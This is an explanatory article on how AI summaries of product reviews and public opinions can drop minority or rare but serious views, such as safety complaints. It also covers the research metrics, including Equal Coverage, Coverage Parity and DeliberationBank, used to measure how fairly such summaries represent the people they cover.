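# AI summaries of many people's opinions: minority views, sentiment and fake reviews

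## How many opinions become one summary

An opinion summary is a short text meant to represent what many people said about one thing, such as a hotel, a phone app or a planned policy. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write, classify and summarise, now produce these summaries in many places where people shop and book. Amazon launched its version in August 2023, as Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions?* reported that week. Apple added summaries to the App Store with iOS 18.4. The American electronics chain Best Buy has run its own system on about 30 million reviews, according to Adhikary, Alqudah and Udayashankar (2025), in *RevieWeaver*. Tripadvisor shows AI summaries on its hotel pages, and Nordqvist (2026), in *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier*, describes a similar feature on the Chinese travel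 site Ctrip. In public affairs, *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) applies the method to discussions on Reddit, and van der Meer (2025), in *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence*, tested a related technique on citizens' comments about COVID-19 policy.

Summaries are in demand because there are so many reviews. Amazon counted nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings from 125 million customers in one year. *LFOSum* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2024) collected an average of 1,500 reviews for each of 500 hotels, about a book's worth of text per hotel. It also cites market research in which most customers read fewer than ten reviews before buying, so the usual alternative to a summary is skimming a few reviews rather than reading them all.

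Researchers differ somewhat on what a good summary should do. Li, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules*, say it should accurately reflect the balance of opinions in the reviews. Nayeem and Rafiei expect it to capture the most common or popular viewpoints. These standards often coincide, but they differ on any view that few people hold.

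Extractive summarisation copies sentences from the originals, while abstractive summarisation writes new ones. Copied sentences are easy to trace to a reviewer, but *OpinioRAG* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2025) notes that the result often reads as disjointed. Newly written text flows better but may contain opinions that nobody expressed. Hybrid systems extract and group fragments first, then write from the groups. LLM summaries on shopping sites are mostly abstractive or hybrid.

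Suppose 100 customers review a portable speaker. Seventy praise the sound, 20 dislike the battery, and 10 report a rare safety fault, overheating while charging.

### Who can drop out at each step

A system has to collect and filter the texts, choose which ones to give the model, group them, weight the groups and write the summary.

The 100 reviewers are only some of the people who bought the speaker, and people with a grievance are more likely to write than contented ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written reviews at a large AI conference, used GPT-5.4 to sort free-text survey answers into themes. It found 13 positive themes and 20 negative ones, and links the difference to this tendency. So 10 reports of overheating in 100 reviews do not mean that a tenth of all speakers overheat. The summary also leaves out the experiences of buyers who wrote nothing.

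Filters then exclude some of the people who did write reviews. Apple's system discards reviews that contain spam, profanity or fraud. Fortune (2023) reported at the launch of Amazon's summaries that they use only reviews from verified purchases. Tripadvisor uses reviews from the previous 12 months. Each rule has a sensible purpose but can also exclude real customers' opinions. Someone who received the speaker as a gift may fail the purchase check, a customer who swears about a scorched table may fail the profanity check, and a 13-month-old report of overheating would be too old for a system with Tripadvisor's 12-month limit.

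The next step is to choose which texts the model receives. When a hotel's reviews exceeded a model's input limit, Nayeem and Rafiei cut the oldest. Other systems take a sample. If the model receives ten of the 100 speaker reviews, drawn at random, the chance that none mentions overheating is 33%. A shopper who reads ten random reviews has the same chance of missing the problem, which is a point in favour of summaries that draw on all 100.

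Grouping can erase a complaint completely. The ten customers with the fault may write "got hot", "burning smell" or "melted the cable", and software may split them into groups too small to matter. It may also merge them with a different complaint. Best Buy's system merges two topics when their names and sample quotes are similar enough, and the merged group takes the name of the topic with more mentions. The system could then combine the ten reports of overheating with the 20 complaints about the battery and label all 30 "battery life". *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) calls a broader form of this loss the "opinion smoothing problem", in which a method collapses varied, detailed opinions into a single sentiment.

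A review can also make more than one point. Suppose three of the ten reviewers praised the sound before describing the fault. A method that assigns each review only one theme might count those three as satisfied. *In your own words* (2026), a study of free-text survey answers, found that 20 of the 74 responses that mentioned "queer" also mentioned "bisexual". One-theme methods cannot represent this overlap. The study also found that shuffling the responses changed the themes that one LLM-based tool identified.

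### Four ways to weight the same hundred reviews

Even if all 100 speaker reviews are intact and correctly grouped, the system still needs a rule for dividing the summary's space. Each rule below produces a different summary.

| Rule | Summary of the speaker reviews | Space for the ten fault reports |
|---|---|---|
| Most common themes (top two) | "Customers love the sound. Some find the battery weak." | None |
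| Proportional | Seven-tenths on the sound, two-tenths on the battery, then "A few report it overheating." | One-tenth |
| One sentence per view | "Customers love the sound. Some find the battery weak. Some report overheating." | About a third |
| Most serious first | "Ten of 100 reviewers report that the speaker overheated while charging. Twenty dislike the battery. Most praise the sound." | The opening, and over half the words |

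Summarizers usually rank opinions by frequency. Apple prioritizes popular topics, with some adjustment for balance, relevance and freshness, and picks comments that agree with the app's overall rating. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* prompts the model for the "top 9 most prevalent themes". Best Buy displays a feature only if it has three or more mentions. The ten fault reports would meet that threshold, but not the minimum of 15 that Nayeem and Rafiei set for search terms in their much larger hotel collections.

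Such a rule can leave out serious but relatively rare issues, which Tripadvisor told Pasola may not emerge as a dominant theme. Pasola investigated Tripadvisor's summaries for the July/August 2026 issue of the British magazine *Which? Travel* and found 102 mentions of food poisoning in the reviews of one resort in Cape Verde. Not every mention was a separate case, but many guests had clearly fallen ill, yet the AI summary described the hotel's cleanliness as "spotless". Tripadvisor does make one exception for severity, automatically withholding summaries where travellers warn of incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault.

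How often reviewers mention a criterion doesn't always show how much it matters. In the peer reviews of scientific papers that Li, Lau and colleagues used, 25% of the opinions were about how far a paper advanced its field and 14% were about its novelty, though the two criteria matter equally.

A proportional rule sounds fairer, and it works if the summary is long enough. In a three-sentence summary, the sound would get 2.1 sentences, the battery 0.6 and the fault 0.3. Rounded to whole sentences, that is two, one and none, so the summary omits the fault again. Apple's summaries run from 100 to 300 characters, which would give the fault, with its one-tenth share, between 10 and 30. Thirty characters is just enough for "A few report it overheating." and ten is enough for "Overheats."

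A summary that gives each view a sentence will include the safety fault, but it will also include trivial complaints. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) describes an Amazon summary that ended with customers' mixed opinions on ease of use. Only four reviews, fewer than 1% of the product's ratings, contained anything like that criticism, but it took up about a third of the summary.

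Putting the most serious matter first avoids this, but only if someone can say what is serious, which can't be determined by counting. The rule also gives a single false report of a fire great influence, so it depends on good filtering beforehand.

The last step is wording the summary, which can mislead readers even when each opinion has been given the right weight. "Some" may mean 20 people or 10. Pasola found that several reviewers of a hotel on the Turkish coast had reported repeated sexual harassment by staff. The closest mention in the AI summary was "Lapses in service noted by a few", which gives a rough idea of how many people complained but doesn't tell readers that the complaints were about harassment.

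### One prompt or themes first

The simplest design gives all the texts to one model and instructs it to summarise them. The model then groups the opinions, weights them and words the summary in a single process, so nobody can inspect these steps separately.

The main alternative is a theme-first pipeline, which finds frequently mentioned themes, scores the sentiment of each (how positive or negative it is), and then writes the summary. In Apple's system, for example, one LLM breaks each review into single-topic statements, another names each statement's topic, and other software merges duplicate topics. The system then selects topics and typical statements, and a third LLM writes the paragraph from those statements alone. Best Buy's writing model likewise receives at most ten positive and ten negative features, with up to ten quotes for each.

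Adhikary and colleagues list cost, reproducibility and control as practical reasons for companies to prefer the pipeline. Best Buy's system, for example, has to analyse each review only once, however often the summary changes. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) adds that models tend to overweight majority views when nobody controls the mix of texts they receive.

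The evidence on quality is more mixed. Li, Lau and colleagues compared a staged system with a single prompt that listed the topics to cover, both using Llama 3.1 70B. They scored how closely the topics in each summary matched those in the reviews, with 1 being a perfect match. The staged system scored 0.99 on hotels and 0.83 on sports shoes, while the single prompt scored 0.37 and 0.49. However, they detected the topics with a component of their own staged system, which may have favoured it. Human judges preferred the staged summary for all ten hotels in the test, but for only four of ten shoes and one of ten research papers.

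Adhikary and colleagues found no significant difference between summaries written from full reviews and those written from extracted themes. Their test averaged about 60 short reviews per product, which a model can easily handle in one prompt. An LLM graded the summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. None of those grades directly measures whether a summary left out a problem reported by ten people, such as an overheating speaker.

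The tendency to neglect material in the middle of a long input, an older objection to the single prompt, is now a minor problem for the largest models, at least when the task is to find an answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the one useful document at different positions in a set of 20. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points depending on the position, compared with 6.8 for a very small model.

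Summarising is different because the model has to balance texts that all matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral, one against), presented in every possible order. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was modest and reached statistical significance on only one of three measures. This is a reason to shuffle the speaker reviews and run the summary more than once, though a test with three long articles is a poor guide to how a model handles hundreds of short comments.

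Pipelines can also miss opinions. They often process large collections in batches; *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* uses batches of 500 quotes and then merges the lists of themes. If each batch can return only nine themes, a complaint that ranks tenth in every batch never reaches the merge, however many people made it in total. But a pipeline can keep a record, so an auditor could look up "overheating, ten mentions, third place" and see which rule removed it.

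### Why something has to go

Better models will reduce careless losses, but some loss is unavoidable. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, prove this with tools from information theory. They call the length of the summary relative to the original its rate, R, and use a function d(S,T) to score how badly a summary S misrepresents a text T. The average of that score is the distortion, D. For each level of distortion there is a minimum rate:

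R_S(D) = min I(S;T | ℓ(T)) / L̄, over all summarisers whose average distortion is at most D.

Here I(S;T | ℓ(T)) measures how much information the summary gives about a text of known length, and L̄ is the average text length. Arda and Yener show that a fixed-rate summariser with distortion D must have a rate of at least R_S(D). This minimum rises as the permitted distortion falls, unless a perfect summary needs no information.

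One example of the trade-off between length and distortion uses four equally likely texts of four characters each and a short list of permitted summaries. With three characters available, a summariser can avoid distortion entirely. With two, the lowest average distortion is 0.25, and with one it is 0.75.

The proof leaves open how to choose d, and that choice determines whose opinions the summary drops. In their experiments, Arda and Yener measure the distance between numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) instead proposes the share of questions about the original that the summary cannot answer. If the questions are whether the speaker sounds good, whether the battery lasts and whether it is safe to charge, the "most common themes" summary cannot answer one of the three, so its loss is a third.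 If d is the share of reviewers left out, the same summary's loss is only 10 of 100.

A third measure could count the people who hold each view and weight the count by harm. Suppose the summary has room for two views, and each fault report counts h times as much as a battery complaint or a word of praise. The 10 fault reports then have a total weight of 10h, compared with 20 for the battery complaints, so the fault belongs in the summary once h exceeds 2. Once h exceeds 7, the fault outweighs even the praise from the 70 people. Software can find the best summary for any given h, but someone has to choose h, and the seller may well choose a lower value than the next buyer would.

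## Measuring whether a summary is fair to the people it covers

Researchers who test summaries for fairness usually sort the original texts into groups, such as positive and negative reviews or left-leaning and right-leaning tweets, and check how well a summary represents each group. The standard quality scores instead compare a machine's summary with a human-written one. Shandilya, Dash and colleagues noted in *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) that these scores do not explicitly measure fairness.

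### Proportional representation

The earlier standard was proportional representation, under which each group should have the same share of the summary as of the input. Formally, a sentence's chance of entering the summary must not depend on its author's group. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) applied this standard to extractive summaries. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to summaries that a model writes itself. It defined a fair summary as one that does not under-represent any group's perspectives, and estimated each group's share by matching the summary to the source documents.

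This standard fails when many reviews make the same point. In the portable speaker example, one sentence can cover all 70 reviewers who praised the sound, but a proportional ten-sentence summary would need seven sentences of praise, and most of them would repeat the first.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, give a similar example that compares two summaries of the same reviews. Two-thirds of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative third is spread evenly over four. One summary scores better on proportional representation but mentions one of the positive topics twice. The other avoids repetition and covers nearly equal proportions of what each side said, and Li and colleagues consider it clearly better. They add that an LLM can report proportions with words like "most" or "a few", without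 giving each side a proportional share of the space.

### Equal Coverage

Their alternative, Equal Coverage, compares how much the documents in each group support the summary. GPT-3.5 first breaks the summary into single facts by splitting compound sentences and removing phrases such as "the reviews say". Software then drops duplicates.

Next, an entailment model, which is software trained to judge whether one text implies another, estimates the probability that each document implies each fact. The review "Lovely sound, but it dies after two hours" should score high on "The battery is weak" and low on "The speaker overheats". The system cuts long documents into chunks of up to 100 words and keeps the highest probability that any chunk achieves:

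p(dᵢ, sⱼ) = max over l of p(dᵢₗ, sⱼ)

Here dᵢ is document i, dᵢₗ is its l-th chunk and sⱼ is fact j in the summary. A document's coverage is its average over all the facts in the summary S:

p(dᵢ) = (1/|S|) Σⱼ p(dᵢ, sⱼ)

Let pₖ be the average coverage of the documents in group k, and p̄ the average for all documents. With K groups, Equal Coverage is the average distance between the two:

EC = (1/K) Σₖ |p̄ − pₖ|

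A lower Equal Coverage score is fairer, and zero means that every group has the same average coverage. Suppose a product has six positive reviews with an average coverage of 0.5 and two negative ones with an average of 0.25. The overall average is (6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.4375. The positive group is 0.0625 above this and the negative group is 0.1875 below it, so the score is (0.0625 + 0.1875) / 2 = 0.125.

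Coverage in this sense is the share of the summary that a document supports, not the share of the document that reaches the summary. If a customer makes a single complaint and the summary faithfully repeats it as one of five facts, the customer's review has a coverage of only 0.2. A review that mentions all five topics in passing could score close to 1. Groups that write longer and more varied reviews therefore have an advantage.

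### Coverage Parity

Equal Coverage ignores direction, so a system that favours negative reviews in every summary can have the same average score as one that favours each side half the time. Li and colleagues designed Coverage Parity to tell the two apart. For each document they calculate c(dᵢ) = p(dᵢ) − p̄, the amount by which its coverage exceeds or falls short of the average for that summary. They then pool these differences across all the summaries:

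CP = (1/K) Σₖ |average of c(dᵢ) over all documents in group k|

In the example above, the average difference is +0.0625 for positive reviews and −0.1875 for negative ones. If the system gives the same coverage to a second product with the same mix of reviews, Coverage Parity is 0.125. If the second summary reverses the coverage, with 0.25 for the six positive reviews and 0.5 for the two negative ones, the differences cancel out and Coverage Parity is zero. Average Equal Coverage is 0.125 in both cases.

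Worse, the differences can also cancel out when a system neglects every minority, provided that each group is in the minority equally often. Suppose the second product has six negative reviews with a coverage of 0.5 and two positive ones with 0.25. The system has now favoured the larger group both times, but Coverage Parity is again zero, which is a perfect score.

### Results for thirteen models

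Li and colleagues tested thirteen LLMs on five datasets, with 300 sets of documents from each. A set contained eight Amazon reviews, 20 or 30 tweets, or four to eight news articles, and the summaries were 50 or 100 words long. For comparison, they also built summaries by copying sentences from the input, which they chose either at random or to make Equal Coverage as low or as high as they could.

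| Dataset and groups | Lowest found | Random sentences | Thirteen LLMs | Highest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (negative, neutral, positive) | 0.017 | 0.062 | 0.068–0.088 | 0.251 |
| Political tweets (left, centre, right) | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.043–0.048 | 0.133 |
| Political news (left, centre, right) | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.078–0.127 | 0.302 |
| Tweets about a person or issue (for, against) | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.025–0.034 | 0.072 |
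| News about a disputed claim (for, against) | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.112–0.142 | 0.358 |

The LLMs' scores lie between 22% and 45% of the way from the lowest value to the highest, so the models were moderately uneven. Randomly copied sentences did at least as well as every LLM on every dataset, probably because a copied sentence often has little support beyond its own author, which leaves coverage low for everyone and the gaps small. Equal Coverage measures only those gaps, so a summary that no document supported would get a perfect score of zero. The score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much the summary covers.

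Coverage Parity showed which groups the models' summaries over-represented. For all thirteen LLMs, the most over-represented group was negative reviews in summaries of reviews, and left-leaning tweets in summaries of tweets. In summaries of news articles, it was the right for ten of the models and the centre for the other three. On single issues, the summaries over-represented supporters in tweets and opponents in news.

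These tilts were small. On the Amazon reviews, Coverage Parity ranged from 0.008 to 0.022, meaning a group's coverage was typically one or two percentage points from the average. The highest value the researchers could produce by choosing sentences was 0.141. COOP, an older summariser, scored 0.048 and favoured positive reviews.

The tilt towards negative reviews also depended on which reviews were in the majority. Li and colleagues published this breakdown for six of the LLMs. When most of a product's reviews were negative, all six favoured the negative ones, and positive reviews fell 3.4 to 7.7 points below average coverage. When most were positive, five of the six favoured the positive ones by at most 1.4 points, while GPT-3.5 still favoured the negative ones.

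The sample deliberately included as many products with mostly negative reviews as products with mostly positive ones. Li and colleagues advise shoppers that LLM summaries may give negative reviews too much weight. Their breakdown suggests that this applies mainly to unpopular products, and that for popular products the bias is slight and usually favours positive reviews.

Which model was fairest depends on the measure. Across the five datasets, Gemma 2 27B did best on Equal Coverage and Llama 2 70B did best on Coverage Parity. Claude 3 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues name as the fairest overall, has the best average across the two measures. GPT-3.5 would have ranked first under proportional representation. All these models date from 2023 or 2024 and several newer generations have followed, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

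### How far to trust the scores

Li and colleagues checked Equal Coverage against human judgement on only 25 summaries, all written by GPT-3.5 from Amazon reviews. They chose summaries on which Equal Coverage and proportional representation disagreed. Three online workers rated each summary as fair or as leaning to one side. Their ratings fitted Equal Coverage better in 17 cases and proportional representation better in eight. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, though if either measure were equally likely to fit better, Equal Coverage would do so in at least 17 of 25 cases about 5% of the time.

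A bigger problem is that the workers were told to apply a version of the coverage standard. They had to work out what percentage of the distinct positive opinions and of the distinct negative opinions the summary mentioned, and rate it as fair if the two percentages were about equal. The test therefore shows that the software roughly reproduces its designers' definition, which is all that Li and colleagues claim for it. It is still unknown whether ordinary readers would choose that definition over a proportional one. The evidence for Coverage Parity comes from resampling the same ratings 5,000 times, so it adds no new judgements.

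The scores also depend on the entailment model. Li and colleagues repeated their calculations with two others and compared how each ranked the LLMs. On Amazon reviews the rankings were similar, with correlations of at least 0.88 for Equal Coverage and 0.73 for Coverage Parity. On political tweets, however, the Coverage Parity ranking from their main entailment model was essentially unrelated to the rankings from the other two (correlations of −0.13 and 0.01). The tilt towards left-leaning tweets was never more than 0.007, so it is one of the weakest findings in the study. The researchers also had no labelled data to check the entailment model's accuracy on reviews or tweets.

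Where such data exist, the results are mixed. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, built 370 summaries of political articles from lists of key points, so they knew what each summary included and omitted. They tested SummaC, an entailment-based score. Li and colleagues had used its method of splitting documents into chunks. SummaC's correlation with the share of key points included was 0.03. SummaC is meant to detect inconsistencies rather than omissions, but its correlation with the share of points that were faithful to the source was also near zero, at −0.02. AlignScore, another automatic score, had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of faithful points.

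*Faithful by Design* (2026) compared three entailment scores with human ratings of 51 clinical trial summaries. The best score had a correlation of 0.30 with the faithfulness ratings.

These tests suggest replacing the entailment model, but they don't refute Equal Coverage, because none of them measured gaps between groups. In the test by Ri and colleagues, a small LLM graded coverage on a five-point scale, and its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the true share of key points. The formulas for Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity would work equally well with probabilities from an LLM.

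### Later uses of the two measures

Three of the same researchers have since used the measures to train models. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) had an LLM write three summaries of each set of documents. The first used the full set. The second left out a tenth of the documents, taken from the most over-represented group, and the third left out a tenth taken from the most under-represented group. The model was trained to imitate the summary with the lowest Equal Coverage score and avoid the one with the highest. Training also gave more weight to pairs of summaries that helped correct the model's tendency to over- or under-represent particular groups across the document sets.

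They applied this to small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. Averaged over three datasets, Equal Coverage fell by between 12% and 21%, and Coverage Parity by between 62% and 73%, so a consistent tilt seems much easier to remove than unevenness within single summaries. When people compared 30 pairs of summaries, they judged the one from this method fairer in 18 pairs and the one from a simpler form of training on the same score fairer in nine.

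Prompting the models to be fair took less computation and lowered Equal Coverage by 6% to 9%, but it made the summaries worse. For Gemma 2, an LLM judge preferred the original summaries on relevance by 51 percentage points.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, applied the measures to AI search, where the sources are the web pages that an answer cites. They analysed 1,100 queries each for Google's AI Overviews and for GPT-4o-mini with web search. Google's system covered pages with a negative tone 13.8 percentage points less than average, and pages from forums and social media 22.1 points less. For GPT-4o-mini, tone made no significant difference. This means that LLM summaries do not always tilt towards negative texts, but it does not contradict the earlier result, because web pages are very different from product reviews.

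*Answer Bubbles* also revealed a flaw in how the measures handle long texts. For each fact, the system keeps the best match from any chunk of the text, so a long page has more chances to match. Short pages scored 21.7 points below average in a subsample of Google's answers. When the researchers averaged over the chunks instead, the gap shrank to 1.1 points. Amazon reviews average 40 words and usually fit into a single chunk, so the flaw matters more for the earlier results on news than for those on reviews.

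The Equal Coverage scores are not comparable between the two studies. *Answer Bubbles* treats every page as its own group, so differences between individual pages raise the score, whereas the original formula averages out differences within a group.

### Equal coverage or proportional space

Even with perfect software, Equal Coverage and proportional representation would often conflict, because they have different goals. Suppose each reviewer of a speaker makes a single point, about the sound, the battery or overheating, and reviewers are grouped by the point they make. A summary with one sentence on each point gives every reviewer a coverage of one-third, so its Equal Coverage score is zero, the best possible. A summary that mentions only the sound and the battery gives the three groups coverages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for a score of 0.18.

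Equal Coverage therefore detects the missing safety fault. But the summary with one sentence per view would also score zero if the third group were a handful of people with a trivial complaint, because the formula doesn't account for how many people hold a view or how serious it is. It also doesn't measure whether words such as "most" and "a few" are accurate, although the case against proportional representation relies partly on them.

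*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) scores equal and proportional representation separately. One of its measures is the gap between the most and least represented political perspectives in a news summary, and another is how far the summary's mix differs from that of the articles. In a simplified case with six left-leaning articles and two right-leaning ones, a summary split equally has no gap, but its mix is 25 percentage points off that of the articles. A summary split three to one matches the articles' mix but has a gap of 50 points.

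They tested 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and no family did well on all five measures. Medium-sized models were generally fairer than the largest ones. With prompts designed to reduce bias, summaries from all three families left out more of the people, places and organisations named in the articles.

Another standard, from voting theory, guarantees representation to any group above a certain size. All these approaches require someone to decide what counts as a group, and that decision can hide a minority completely. Suppose an analyst sorts the speaker reviews only into 70 positive and 30 negative ones. Of the negative reviews, 20 criticize the battery and ten report overheating. A summary makes two points about the sound, which all 70 positive reviews support, and three about the battery, which all 20 battery reviews support. Average coverage is 0.4 for both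 groups, because the negative group combines 20 reviews with a coverage of 0.6 and ten with none. Equal Coverage is therefore zero, even though the summary never mentions the overheating.

One way to measure fairness is to score how well the summary represents each person separately. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) does this for debates in the European Parliament. An LLM reads only the summary and reconstructs what each speaker said, and software then compares the reconstruction with the original speech. A speaker left out of the summary gets a low score because the LLM has nothing to reconstruct.

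In the paper's toy example, three people argue about buying doughnuts for the office. A standard similarity score gives 0.71 to a summary that omits one of them and 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase that includes all three. Scoring speaker by speaker narrowly reverses the order, giving 0.51 to the summary with the omission and 0.56 to the paraphrase. The reconstruction step seems reliable, as three experts who checked it for 30 speakers judged it accurate 96% of the time.

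Cunningham and colleagues used the method to test five LLMs on 1,242 speeches from 50 debates. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers more accurately than later ones. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B, left out many of the speakers in the middle. GPT-5 showed much less of this position bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the bias, but summarising each speech first and then combining the summaries reduced it.

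Huang, Maab and Yamagishi found no significant effect of order in their sets of news articles, which were all under 5,000 words. The number of texts may explain the difference from the debates, which averaged about 25 speeches each. If so, order is more likely to affect summaries of large collections of reviews than summaries of small ones.

The reconstruction method needs a summary that names its speakers, and summaries of reviews and survey answers rarely name theirs. For anonymous comments, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) uses a trained judge to give each opinion a representativeness score from 0 to 1 for how well the summary captures it.

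## Which opinions are left out

Scoring a summary separately for each person shows whose views it represents poorly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues, does this for public debates on policy and everyday life. A February 2026 revision changed some of the findings but kept the main one, that LLM summaries represent minority views less well than other views. The measured difference is fairly small and depends heavily on the scoring software.

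### Three thousand opinions and 4,500 judgements

The dataset, DeliberationBank, covers ten questions. Five are two-sided, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs will help or harm the United States. The other five are open-ended, such as how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion in their own words, making 3,000 opinions in all.

Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and another 4,500 people judged them, six for each summary. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Each judge also compared the summary with a second one.

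The main experiment tested 18 LLMs on 11 input sizes, from 10 opinions to 300, with three summaries each time, and scored every summary against every opinion that went into it. This required about 700,000 scores, far more than people could supply, so the researchers trained DeliberationJudge, a small language model that reads the question, one person's opinion and the summary, and returns four scores between 0 and 1. It takes 0.03 seconds per score, or about six hours in total. Most of the LLMs they tried as judges needed more than eight seconds per score, which would take over two months if run one at a time.

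The 18 models had similar scores. Averaged over the four points, these ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Eleven models did better on the two-sided questions than on the open ones. One of the harder questions was about internet influencers, on which opinions varied widely.

The models were asked for an overall summary, with percentages instead of absolute numbers. They weren't asked to include minority views, so the results show what LLMs do by default.

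### The judge behind the scores

On 900 human judgements set aside for testing, DeliberationJudge's scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For representativeness alone, DeliberationJudge's correlation was 0.50, so its scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Its lead was smaller here, since GPT-5 reached 0.42 after seeing five worked examples.

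Even 0.50 may overstate how well the software works. The researchers split the judgements at random, and six people rated each summary, so almost every summary in the test set also appeared in the training set with other people's ratings. The software could do fairly well by learning which summaries and topics people liked in general. A test on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, removed that advantage. The rank correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. For a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the same judgements, the correlation for representativeness also fell, from 0.29 to 0.16. Anyone who wants to use the software on a new public consultation should first collect new human ratings.

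DeliberationJudge is also a poor guide to which LLM represents people best. Its informativeness ranking of the five models behind the 750 summaries matched people's ranking exactly, but its representativeness ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with theirs. A random ranking of five models would agree at least that well about one time in six.

General-purpose LLM judges can also be swayed by the order in which they see two summaries. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four of these models 1,200 pairs of summaries, each pair in both orders, and had them pick the better one. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and in 53% for the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would reverse it in 50%. DeliberationJudge avoids this problem because it scores one summary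 at a time.

### Two definitions of a minority

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on AI in people's lives, and had the models summarise each set. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who answered yes became the self-reported minority, and those who answered no or were unsure became the comparison group.

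This definition lets people judge for themselves whether they hold a minority view, but they can misjudge how common their views are. The question also asked about the whole country, while the summary covers only the participants, so someone could truthfully report a minority view that hundreds of other participants shared.

The revised paper adds a second definition based on the text alone. It uses a standard method called the local outlier factor to find opinions unlike those around them. Software represents each opinion as a point, with similar texts close together. For an opinion o, it finds the k nearest other opinions, Nₖ(o), and calculates how densely packed that neighbourhood is:

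lrdₖ(o) = 1 / [average of max(kdist(p), d(o,p)) over all p in Nₖ(o)]

Here d(o,p) is the distance between opinions o and p, and kdist(p) is the distance from p to its own k-th nearest neighbour. Taking the larger of the two prevents near-duplicates from distorting the result. The outlier factor then compares the neighbours' density with the opinion's own:

LOFₖ(o) = [average of lrdₖ(p) over all p in Nₖ(o)] / lrdₖ(o)

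A value near 1 means that the opinion is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. Suppose one opinion's average distance to its neighbours is 0.6, and each neighbour's average distance to its own neighbours is 0.2. The opinion's density is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and each neighbour's is 1/0.2, or 5, so the opinion's outlier factor is 3.

The two definitions pick out groups that overlap by less than 10%. For example, a participant may feel alone in opposing tariffs but express that opposition in the same words as many others. Another may hold the most common view but support it with an unusual story, such as one about importing harpsichord strings.

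The text-based method can also miss small groups who agree with each other. If 30 of the 1,000 participants made the same rare argument in similar words, they would be each other's neighbours, and with a k below 30 their outlier factors would be close to 1. In the portable speaker example, the method could fail to flag ten similar reports of overheating. Neither definition can therefore replace counting how many people made each point.

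### What a gap of 0.08 means

Representativeness is lower for the minority under both definitions. The gaps can be converted into rating points, because one point on the five-point rating scale corresponds to 0.125 on the judge's scale, which the researchers extended to fit the comparisons between summaries.

| Groups compared | Gap in the judge's score | Equivalent on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
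| Self-reported minority and others, tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 points |
| Self-reported minority and others, AI | About 0.02 | About 0.16 points |
| Unusual texts and others, the two questions | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.24 and 0.32 points |
| Random groups | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 points |

A wider check on all ten questions found a gap of about 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

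A gap of 0.08 could arise because the summaries left out some minority opinions or because they described them vaguely, so it does not mean that they omitted 8% of minority opinions. Suppose the judge gives 0.65 to an opinion that the summary captures well and 0.25 to one that it leaves out. If the summary captured every majority opinion well but left out a fifth of the minority ones, the minority's average would be 0.57 and the gap would be 0.08. The gap would be the same if the summary mentioned every minority opinion in slightly vague terms and each scored 0.57. A policymaker would want to know which of these had happened, because only the first summary hides some people's views completely.

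The scores also don't come from the minority participants, but from software that estimated how well the summary represented their written opinions. If DeliberationJudge is worse at recognising an unusual argument in a summary, it will give that argument a low score even when the summary includes it. Random groups can't reveal this problem, because each contains a similar mix of ordinary and unusual opinions. The software could also understate the gap, because imperfect predictions of people's ratings tend to stay close to the average. Asking the participants to rate the summaries would settle the matter, at least for these two questions.

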